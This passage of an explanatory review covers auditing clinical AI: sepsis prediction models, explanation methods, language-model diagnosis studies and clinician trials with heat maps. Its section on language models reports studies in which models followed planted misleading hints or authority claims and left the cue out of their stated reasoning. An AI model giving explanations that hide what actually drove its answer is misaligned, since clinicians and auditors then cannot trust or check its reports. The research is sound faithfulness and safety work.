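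This does not prove that the model was relying on clinicians' actions, because it also had less data early in a stay. The median number of laboratory and medication orders on record was 22 when clinicians first acted and 79 when patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. When they discarded the later predictions, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15. More than half of Epic's drop could have occurred because sepsis is harder to predict early. The rest is consistent with reliance on clinicians' actions, and Kamran and colleagues think both causes contributed.

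Shapley values might have shown which orders mattered most. The timing test only hints at this, with an AUC of 0.53 before blood cultures and 0.61 before fluids. But a hospital can run the timing test on any product that records its scores, without access to the model.

### The revised model

Epic released a new model in 2022 and adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can also adjust the model using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, while more than 100 organisations still used the old model.

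These figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), a test of the new model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Each system had adjusted the model locally. To make the results comparable, the team chose the threshold in each system that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
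|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Sepsis prevalence | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model outperformed the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. But at least 74% of the new model's alerts were false. MetroHealth had the highest specificity, but its positive predictive value was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

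The new model seems to depend less on clinicians' actions. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC at Michigan fell from 0.82 to 0.80. The old model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, but this is only a rough comparison because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

Under Sepsis-3 as the team applied it, a patient counts as having sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, so cases that everyone missed do not appear in the data. An alert could also prompt the orders that later make it count as correct, although sepsis rates did not rise after the new model arrived. The team excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so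 a sensitivity of 60% among the rest means the model flagged about 42% of all cases in time.

Even a timely alert may come later than doctors would want. The median warning at the four systems ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours before patients met the criteria. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before that point.

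Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new model without local adjustment on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. It ran silently, so it could not have influenced the staff. Using each patient's highest score, the team found an AUC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%. These fell to 0.62 and 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one, when the team judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The first method makes the model look better partly because patients without sepsis had shorter stays (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis) and so had less time to set off a false alarm.

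Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. In Boston, however, muting alerts for eight hours lowered the AUC further, to 0.53. An early false alarm can suppress a later, correct alert.

Alerts that are mostly false may still help some patients. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Siwicki reports a study at MetroHealth in which Epic's warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in time to antibiotics. The effect of alerts may depend largely on how staff respond. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a survey about 362 alerts from a sepsis warning system, in which 30% of nurses and 9% of doctors and other providers said an alert had led to a change in care.

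### Attributions and simpler checks

A Shapley value explains a score but doesn't show whether the score is wrong. Two patients might have the same high lactate, fast heart rate and antibiotic order. One has sepsis, while the other has just had a seizure, which can raise both lactate and heart rate, and is taking antibiotics for an old wound. The model gives both a score of 60, with 16 points attributed to lactate, 4 to heart rate and 30 to the antibiotic order, so only a diagnosis can distinguish them. An auditor who finds that antibiotic orders drive the false alarms must also check whether they drive the true alarms equally. If they do, removing the input might eliminate as many correct alerts as false ones.

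Some simpler checks require only scores and diagnoses. A hospital can use them to choose its own threshold, which matters because the threshold for the same sensitivity is 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Epic suggested 25 as a starting point for evaluating the new model, but that threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. The hospital can also check calibration, which is whether a score corresponds to the right level of risk. The new model's score is not a probability, so the hospital must record how many of its patients at each score go on to develop sepsis.

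These checks should come first, but neither changes how the model ranks patients. At a fixed sensitivity, recalibrating the scores leaves the same false alarms. To reduce them, the developers have to change the inputs or retrain the model, or the hospital has to exclude some patients. Attributions can help them decide which inputs or patients to start with.

*Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many alerts such a review could remove at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The alerts followed fixed rules. One, for example, reminded staff that a patient was due for a flu vaccine. Staff accepted only 12.3% of the alerts. The researchers trained a model to predict which alerts staff would accept, then used explanation methods other than Shapley values to extract simple rules from it. One of these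 rules showed that staff ignored a warning about painkillers in pregnancy when it appeared on the ward for women who had already given birth.

The team classed 96 of 1,727 candidate suggestions as helpful because they either matched changes the hospital had already made or were approved by clinicians. The team estimated from past records that these 96 together could have eliminated 278,807 of nearly three million alerts, or 9.3%. Two alerts accounted for about 92% of that estimated reduction, one of which reminded staff to record that a patient had arrived in bed.

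An alert can be valid even when staff reject it. One suggestion was to switch off a suicide-risk warning for staff in a psychiatric consultation department because they rarely accepted it. Clinicians refused because a provider's department does not affect whether a patient is in danger, and they proposed retraining the staff instead. The explanation was correct about how staff behaved, but a person had to decide whether the alert or the behaviour was at fault.

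### Smallest sufficient sets of findings

Shapley values divide a score among the inputs, but staff receive an alert that either fires or doesn't. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of findings that guarantees the output, whatever the values of the other inputs. Dropping any one finding removes the guarantee.

If the three-input model triggers an alert at a score of 40, the abductive explanation for the patient who scored 60 is high lactate plus an antibiotic order. Together they guarantee a score of at least 56 whatever the heart rate, and neither is enough without the other. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 30, the antibiotic order becomes sufficient by itself, since every combination that includes it scores at least 34. The Shapley values are the same at both thresholds, so the auditor could not tell from them that every antibiotic order now triggers an alert.

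Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, use these explanations to audit diagnostic models. They start with a critical symptom, a finding or combination of findings that clinicians regard as enough for a diagnosis. For each patient who has it, the auditor checks that the model makes the diagnosis. If it does, the software looks for a sufficient set that leaves out the critical symptom. If there is one, the model could have reached the right answer on other grounds, which Sonna and Grastien count as a misalignment with clinical reasoning. That standard seems too strict for many diseases, where several independent sets of findings may each justify the same diagnosis.

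The guarantee covers only the model's output, so a set of findings can be sufficient for an alert and still be poor evidence of sepsis. The guarantee is also hard to establish, because the revised Epic model has 66 inputs, far too many for software to try every combination. The auditor would need access to the model and a method that can analyze its structure. She could then check whether any alert has an explanation made up entirely of staff orders. If one does, the alert will fire for every patient with those orders, however normal their vital signs and test results.

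## Language-model diagnoses audited step by step

A language model writes its own chain-of-thought explanation, whereas heat maps and Shapley values come from a separate calculation. A doctor can check the model's stated reasons against the patient's chart, but she cannot tell by reading them whether they produced the diagnosis. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) traces this concern to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that irrelevant features of a question could influence a model's answer without appearing in its explanation.

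Researchers test faithfulness by changing the question. If they remove a fact that the explanation relies on, the answer should change. If they plant a misleading cue and the answer moves towards it, a faithful explanation should mention the cue.

### Removing what the explanation cites

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six language models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered and cited clinical concepts as the basis for its answer. The team then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. One question described a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect. Deleting the heart defect changed GPT-4o-mini's answer, but deleting the facial abnormalities did not. Across all six models, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when deleted.

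The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often reach the right answer by a shortcut and justify it afterwards. The difference could also have simpler causes. An easy question may contain several findings that each point to the right answer, so deleting one doesn't change the answer even if the model used them all. Models also sometimes change their answers when the same question is repeated. The least consistent of the six gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs, and the team's score does not subtract changes that would have happened without a deletion. Such changes are probably more common on questions that are hard for the model.

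*Walk the Talk?* (2025) reduces this problem by collecting 50 responses to each question. It compares the concepts that influenced a model's answers with those its explanations implied were important. GPT-3.5 had a moderate faithfulness score of 0.50, with a 90% interval of 0.18 to 0.77. The newer models tested scored lower, so better models do not necessarily give more faithful explanations.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 exam questions and blanked out the content of individual reasoning steps. Blanking out a single step changed the answer about 10% of the time. They report that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, and take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But ChatGPT-5 got 92 of the 100 questions right, so its correction rate is based on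 only eight questions. All three models became slightly less accurate overall when steps were removed.

### Planting a misleading cue

Afolabi and colleagues also added a hint to each question naming one option as correct. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT followed it in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. About half of Claude's explanations mentioned the hint, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. This is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than the removal tests provide, since the hint plainly affected the answers.

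A hospital record can contain misleading cues without anyone planting them, for example when doctors copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared two kinds of cue on 8,627 questions. One was a made-up clinical claim supporting a wrong option, and the other simply asserted that the option was correct. The models chose that option at these rates:

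| Model | Made-up evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

An assertion raised GPT-5.4's rate by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority, but by only 4 when it was attributed to the patient.

Linzmayer and Elhadad then checked 1,153 of the questions to see whether the models mentioned the cue, looking separately at the reply and at the reasoning trace, the working text a model generates before it replies. The cue was missing from at most 19% of traces, but the bare assertion was missing from 73% to 93% of replies. In 61% to 88% of the replies that left out the assertion, the model had adopted the wrong answer.

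Whether an auditor can detect the influence therefore depends on which text she can read. Linzmayer and Elhadad used another language model to spot answers that a cue had corrupted. It caught 78% of them, at a false-positive rate of 5%, when it had guidance on what to look for and could read an open model's trace. It never caught more than 32% from replies alone. The companies behind the leading models withhold the full trace, so a hospital using one of those models would usually have only the reply.

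Even a complete trace can omit the cue that shaped it. The team took 40 traces in which the 14B model had adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the cue. A reader looking for an admission of influence would have missed all 40. The team cut each trace at successive points, attached the first part to a copy of the question without the cue, and let the model finish. The wrong answer became more likely as they included more of the trace, even though neither the question nor the trace mentioned the cue.

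### Replaying a hospital stay

Hospital staff must decide on tests and treatment before they have a diagnosis, as results arrive over several days, whereas exam questions supply all the facts at once and ask for one answer. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, a preprint that may not have been peer reviewed, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited these intermediate decisions. The paper covers 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 American admissions from the MIMIC-IV research database, and 108 teaching cases from the ASCENT benchmark.

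For the Chinese admissions, software split each record into events and worked out the day staff could have known each result. The first checkpoint was admission, and each later day with new results added another. At each checkpoint, the AI system received only the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions, not the treating doctors' assessments or plans. When a result's timing was uncertain, the team released it on the latest plausible day, so that mistakes would delay information rather than reveal it early. The system had to list possible diagnoses, order tests, recommend treatment and decide where the patient should go next. At the last checkpoint, it gave a final diagnosis.

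The team also ran the Chinese cases with the complete record visible from the start. Final diagnoses were acceptable about as often as with checkpoints (77.8% versus 77.4%). But in 51% of the intermediate decisions, the systems explicitly relied on results that did not yet exist, which a final accuracy score would not have revealed.

### Scoring validity and harm

Chen and colleagues divide each decision into parts, including any necessary action the system left out. They rate each part for clinical validity, from 2 (acceptable) to 0 (unacceptable), and for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The whole decision takes the lowest validity score and the highest harm score. Suppose a patient has chest pain at rest and a normal first troponin test, which looks for heart damage. A decision might score as follows:

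| Part of the decision | Validity | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects unstable angina | 2 | 0 |
| Keeps the patient on a monitored ward | 2 | 0 |
| Does not repeat the troponin test | 0 | 2 |
| Whole decision | 0 | 2 |

A decision with a harm score of 2 or 3 counts as "potentially unsafe". Acceptability is scored separately from harm, so a pointless blood test can be rated unacceptable but harmless, and a reasonable treatment can still be rated as carrying a real risk.

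A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored every decision. It had the patient's documented final diagnosis and a physician-written list of that disease's risks, but was instructed to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time.

Clinicians then rescored 300 of the 1,289 trajectories, each of which is one system's path through one case. Three annotators rated every decision without seeing the judge's scores or the system's name, and the team used the median of their ratings. A senior physician resolved large differences in ratings and disputes over critical actions.

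The team used these ratings to correct the judge's rates. Imagine 100 trajectories with correct final diagnoses, of which the judge flags 80 as unsafe and clears 20. Clinicians review 20 of the flagged trajectories and confirm ten, then review ten of the cleared ones and find one unsafe. The estimated number of unsafe trajectories is

80 × (10/20) + 20 × (1/10) = 42.

The calibrated rate is 42%, compared with the judge's 80%. Calibration corrects for false alarms and missed harm, but it relies on the clinicians' standard of what counts as unsafe.

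### Unsafe steps behind correct diagnoses

Among trajectories that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, the calibrated results were:

| | Chinese hospital | MIMIC-IV | ASCENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one potentially unsafe decision | 55.2% | 76.2% | 39.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 42.9–66.9% | 59.5–87.5% | 25.8–55.3% |
| At least one unacceptable decision | 24.8% | 51.0% | 24.3% |

The three sources are not directly comparable. Data rules prevented the use of the two strongest models on the MIMIC-IV records, and the rate at the Chinese hospital rises to 63.6% when counting only the three single models that ran on every source. ASCENT cases also had fewer checkpoints, so the models had fewer chances to make an unsafe decision.

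The most common failure the physicians identified at the Chinese hospital was omitting urgent actions (42% of failures), followed by settling on a diagnosis too early (15%). GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of its trajectories there, but 35.2% of those successful trajectories included a potentially unsafe decision. A hospital choosing software by diagnostic accuracy would not learn which urgent tests or treatments the software tends to omit.

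These rates describe what might have happened if staff had followed the software, since no patient received care based on it. Severe potential harm appeared in 11.3% of the Chinese trajectories with acceptable diagnoses. Chen and colleagues did not score the treating doctors' decisions the same way, so the audit does not show whether the software was more dangerous than ordinary care.

### New risks after a correction

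A doctor who notices an unsafe suggestion can reject it or explain what is wrong. To compare these responses, Chen and colleagues restarted the system from the first error in a trajectory and varied the feedback. Clinicians rated the results for 150 errors.

| Feedback | Error resolved at next checkpoint | New potentially unsafe problem within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
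| Told only to reconsider | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Given a correction and the reasons for it | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Telling the system to reconsider was hardly better than saying nothing. A detailed correction usually fixed the error, but it introduced new problems more often than a bare rejection did, by 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). Only 39.6% of corrected trajectories resolved the error with a defensible decision and stayed free of new unsafe problems for two checkpoints.

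Chen and colleagues suggest that the systems kept following a correction after new results had made it out of date. Claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new problems after a correction and 13% after a rejection, which fits this idea but leaves most of the new problems unexplained. A model drafted the corrections, and clinicians rated only 72% of them as clinically valid. The clinicians confirmed only 84 of the 150 original errors, but new problems increased by about the same amount, 11 points, among those 84.

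### The language model as judge

The judge was least reliable on harm, which the audit most needed to measure. It rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the physician standard. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the physician standard was 0.21 for potentially unsafe decisions and 0.54 for the final diagnosis. When the judge rated the potential harm severe, physicians chose a lower rating 71% of the time.

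The measured rate of unsafe decisions depends on which language model is the judge. In a sample of the Chinese trajectories, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged a potentially unsafe decision in 74.5% of those that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, and Qwen flagged one in 98.0%. An auditor who relied on a language model alone could make a product look safer by changing the judge.

Clinicians also disagree about harm. In a pilot, ten annotators rated whether each of the same 50 decisions was potentially unsafe, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.16. The two Swiss internists who reviewed records for diagnostic errors reached 0.43. The annotators knew the final diagnosis, so they judged with hindsight. The senior physicians who settled disputes were also on the research team and had helped define the criteria. The 55.2% is therefore an estimate by one panel's standard, and another panel might reach a noticeably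 different figure. It is still better evidence than the judge's uncorrected rate, because readers can see the method and the extent of disagreement.

### A probability for every option

The checkpoint audit can locate an unsafe decision without relying on the system's written reasons, but it does not establish which evidence led to that decision. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also a preprint, describes Decision2Care, a system designed to make that evidence easier to identify. The system writes no reasoning. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every option on a list, such as ordering a scan, examining the patient or making a diagnosis. Separate software then follows fixed rules. For example, it takes the most probable action, and it orders a particular blood test if the probability that the patient needs it is at least 0.5.

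The software saves the question, the evidence and all the probabilities, so an auditor can remove a result and run the step again. In one case, a patient had abdominal pain shortly after surgeons removed her gallbladder. From the history alone, the model still gave gallbladder inflammation a probability of 0.89 and the correct diagnosis, a clot in the lungs, only 0.05. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after an abdominal CT scan and 0.96 after a chest CT.

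Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care on 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. It made the correct diagnosis in 86.5% of cases. A language-model agent called MIRA-v2 scored 86.1%, 89.9% and 91.7% with three different underlying models. Decision2Care was significantly less accurate than the two better versions of the agent, so a hospital might have to accept more errors in exchange for a clearer record. Decision2Care took about two seconds per case, while the agent took more than 90.

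The team then deleted evidence from the completed charts and repeated the diagnosis. Removing two pancreatic enzyme results lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points in the 37 pancreatitis cases that had them. Removing any other source of evidence made no difference in pancreatitis. Researchers use the same kind of removal test on written explanations, and here the system depended on the tests a doctor would expect.

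### Four confident errors

After each case, Decision2Care also estimated the probability that its diagnosis was right. At a threshold of 0.70, it kept 269 cases and sent the other 277 to a clinician. In the run the team examined most closely, 67 of the 71 errors were among the cases sent to a clinician, and the other four were among those it kept.

To trace these four cases, the team asked the model again for its diagnosis and confidence after every step. In each case, confidence rose when one imaging report arrived, from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85. The team then removed that type of imaging from the chart and repeated the diagnosis.

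| Recorded diagnosis | Decision2Care's diagnosis | Without the imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatitis caused by gallstones | Gallbladder inflammation | Still wrong |
| Gallbladder inflammation | Gallstones without inflammation | Correct |
| Gallbladder inflammation | Blocked bile duct | Correct |
| Gallbladder inflammation | Bleeding into the abdomen | Correct |

In the pancreatitis case, the ultrasound report described the findings as compatible with gallbladder inflammation, and Decision2Care adopted that diagnosis without ordering the pancreatic enzyme tests. When the team added the enzyme result, the diagnosis stayed the same but confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician. The saved record shows both the misleading report and the missing test, whereas an accuracy score would show only a wrong answer. A checkpoint audit could have caught the missing test before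 the final diagnosis.

The last case in the table is less clearly a mistake. The CT scan was taken the day after surgeons removed the gallbladder, and its report described a collection of blood. Decision2Care diagnosed the bleeding, but the hospital had recorded the disease that led to the operation.

All four cases involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas, but four are too few to establish a failure mode. Removing CT reports lowered accuracy by 24.4 percentage points across the 303 cases that had them, so making the system ignore imaging would not help. An auditor could instead change only the suspect phrase in a report, run the case again and repeat the test on other patients whose reports contain similar wording.

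The probabilities show that a report changed the diagnosis, but not how the model combined the report's words with the rest of the chart. They also may not explain why the system ordered a particular test, because the list of possible diagnoses comes from a separate question that does not control the next action.

One of Bao and colleagues' main claims about treatment rests on a language model's ratings. Claude Opus 5.5 rated 88.2% of Decision2Care's drug decisions as consistent with guidelines, compared with 81.4% for the care patients received on their first day. Given the disagreements over harm in the checkpoint audit, a hospital should have clinicians check a sample of those ratings before concluding that the software prescribes better than its doctors.

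## Clinicians shown heat maps from accurate and biased models

Regulators expect explanations to help in patient care as well as in audits. They assume that a clinician who can see the basis of a recommendation can notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption by showing clinicians heat maps and annotated scans, sometimes from software the researchers had deliberately made unreliable.

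### What the rules assume

In the United States, the assumption helps to decide which software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision support from regulation as a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration interprets the exemption. Software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
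2. It works with medical information, such as test results in a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional and leaves the judgment to her.
4. It lets her review the basis of each recommendation independently, and its developer does not intend her to rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how they built and tested it, and which patients the data came from. The output should also show any problems with the individual patient's data, such as a missing test result. The FDA doesn't ask for heat maps or Shapley values, though it says a professional will understand a recommendation better if she can see how the software applied its logic to her patient.

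The FDA's guidance counts failing to act because the software gave no prompt as a form of automation bias. The agency considers automation bias more likely when a professional has little time, so software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It does intend to oversee the same program if the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

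The FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing to check whether they meet the fourth criterion. A product could therefore qualify without evidence that clinicians who review its reasoning catch its errors.

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar assumption about high-risk systems, which include medical diagnostic software, as Wadie, Zakher and colleagues note in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026). Article 13 requires developers to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Neither article prescribes a particular kind of explanation.

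These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Image classifiers do not qualify for the American exemption because its first criterion excludes software that analyses images. Heat map experiments therefore test the FDA's assumption about clinicians on software that the agency regulates anyway.

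### A model that treated old age as pneumonia

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the assumption directly in a study published in 2023. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 American states. The clinicians read up to nine short accounts of real patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways) was a cause.

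The main comparison uses eight of the nine cases. Clinicians diagnosed two without any software, and their accuracy of 73.0% was the baseline. Three cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models. The team trained it to estimate a patient's age from the X-ray, then presented its output to clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia. It gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia whatever the state of their lungs. In the published example, the heat map highlights the collarbones, chest bones and spine, where low bone density suggests old age. The patient did not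 have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

This fault should have been relatively easy to notice, because doctors know that pneumonia affects the lungs, not the collarbones. But a clinician might never think that a model could use the printed mark or the contrast of portable X-rays as a shortcut.

The changes in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were:

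| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model did far more harm than the accurate one did good. If the estimates without heat maps held in practice, clinicians would be worse off on average once more than about one prediction in five was biased:

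2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 20%.

With heat maps, the same calculation gives about 33%. However, this average doesn't show which patients are worse off. If the software is biased only for people over 80, they bear the whole loss while younger patients get the benefit.

### How to read a 2.3-point difference

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 percentage points better than those who saw predictions alone. (The table gives 2.2 because of rounding.) The 95% confidence interval for this difference, −2.7 to 7.2, includes zero, so the trial did not show that heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model.

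The trial also did not show that heat maps are useless. At the top of the interval, they would prevent about seven wrong judgments in every 100, or nearly two-thirds of those the biased model caused. At the bottom, they would add almost three. The trial was too small to show which is closer to the truth. Judging by the width of the interval, researchers would need roughly nine times as many clinicians, or more than 4,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.3 points.

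There is much stronger evidence that heat maps did not solve the problem. Clinicians who saw them were still 9.1 points less accurate than at baseline, and the interval excludes a loss smaller than 4.9 points. A regulator who relies on clinicians to catch errors needs most of the harm to disappear, but most of it probably remained with heat maps.

The apparent 1.5-point benefit of heat maps with the accurate model is also uncertain, because the two intervals in the table overlap for most of their length. If heat maps had simply made clinicians more willing to accept any output, they would have raised accuracy with the accurate model and lowered it with the biased one. The estimates don't follow that pattern, but they are too imprecise to rule it out.

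### Why clinicians may not use a visible fault

In the published example, the heat map seems to have been faithful and to have made the fault visible, since the model did depend on age and the map marked bones outside the lungs. Clinicians who still diagnosed pneumonia either didn't recognise the fault or recognised it and followed the prediction anyway, and the accuracy figures cannot show which.

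Jabbour said in the University of Michigan article that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A clinician cannot tell from a bright collarbone that the model is estimating age. She may think the software has detected something in the bones that she cannot see, or that the colours are slightly out of place. She may also reason, correctly, that old people often get pneumonia. A sentence saying that the score depended on the patient's age might have been easier to use, but the trial used only images as explanations.

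Clinicians who reject the prediction still have to make the diagnosis themselves. They were wrong about 27% of the time at baseline, so even a perfect warning would only have returned them to that error rate.

The trial differed from hospital work in ways that could make its results too pessimistic or too optimistic. Half the predictions were biased, which is probably more than a hospital would tolerate for long, and the clinicians saw only six predictions each, so they had little chance to learn when the software went wrong. But they also worked without the distractions of a hospital ward, and a real shortcut may be much harder to see than one whose heat map highlights the skeleton.

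Experience with the software may help less than hoped. Vinas and colleagues (2026) found that 223 physicians failed to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. Outcomes in a hospital are often harder to interpret. If a doctor accepts the software's wrong diagnosis of pneumonia and the patient recovers for another reason, the doctor may conclude that the antibiotics worked and the software was right.

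### Brain tumours and broken arms

Heat maps also added little in a study of brain tumours. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation on the glioma grading task*, asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade tumours from MRI scans. Their average accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with a classifier's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The 0.8-point gain from adding heat maps could easily be due to chance.

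The classifier was right about 88% of the time, so the neurosurgeons could get most of their improvement by agreeing with it. To do much better than the classifier, they had to recognise its mistakes on the remaining 12% or so of scans. The study therefore had few cases that could test whether heat maps help clinicians notice a classifier's mistakes.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used a much worse classifier. It had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations from an Australian hospital's collection. Twelve of the 21 were normal, so calling every examination normal would have been just as accurate.

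The participants were 40 qualified radiographers (the staff who take X-rays) and 54 students. Each got three randomly chosen examinations of the arm or hand. They first judged the images unaided, then saw the heat maps and could change their judgments, and later saw the classifier's diagnosis with its percentage confidence. The feedback improved accuracy except when the classifier was wrong or when students judged examinations that showed an abnormality. Participants reported less trust in the AI at the end of the study than at the beginning.

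Feedback from a correct classifier helps, as expected, but a good explanation should also protect people when the classifier is wrong. The combination of heat maps, diagnoses and confidence figures did not. The sequence makes it difficult to say how much the maps themselves contributed. Participants saw them before they saw the classifier's diagnosis, so they had to guess whether a bright area meant a fracture. They also looked at each image again, and no comparison group took a second look without feedback.

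### Doctors who reject correct advice

Under-reliance can also reduce accuracy. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) compared it with over-reliance in 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees from ten countries. Participants examined the same 50 head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull in three sessions. They read each scan once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan.

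*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports results from a *Lancet Digital Health* paper that appears to be the published version of this study. The participants included 50 radiologists and 75 people with less expertise, and the AI was right on 80% of the scans. Both accounts conclude that rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting incorrect advice. Participants tended to reject correct advice when they were uncertain.

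According to Gaube and colleagues, the annotations made people less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. This is a better result for explanations than Jabbour and colleagues obtained. One possible reason is that an annotation can help without revealing anything about how the model works. If it marks a faint patch of blood that the doctor overlooked, she can judge the patch herself, whereas a heat map over a collarbone gives her no new sign of disease to examine.

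The headline figure needs some care. Yesil gives an odds ratio of 1.84 for diagnostic accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.49 to 2.28. The odds are the number of right answers for every wrong one. A doctor who is right on 80% of scans has odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying by 1.84 gives

4 × 1.84 = 7.36, or about 88% right.

But this figure compares correct, annotated advice with no AI, so it combines the benefits of the prediction and the annotations. It also leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong. A hospital therefore cannot use the figure to estimate how much accuracy it would gain by adding annotations to a product it already uses.

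The annotations did not clearly save time either. With correct annotated advice, participants read each scan 1.8 seconds faster than without AI, but the confidence interval runs from 3.8 seconds faster to 0.2 seconds slower. They felt more confident and rated annotated advice as more useful than a prediction alone. Less expert participants valued the annotations most.

### The balance depends on the software

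Jabbour and colleagues found serious harm from following incorrect predictions, while Gaube and colleagues found more harm from rejecting correct ones. These results are compatible because the number of each kind of error depends on how often the software is right.

Imagine doctors who reject 20% of correct outputs and accept 40% of incorrect ones. They are making yes-or-no diagnoses, so rejecting a correct output always produces an error. In 100 cases, they would make these errors:

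| Software's accuracy | Errors from rejecting correct outputs | Errors from accepting incorrect outputs |
|---|---|---|
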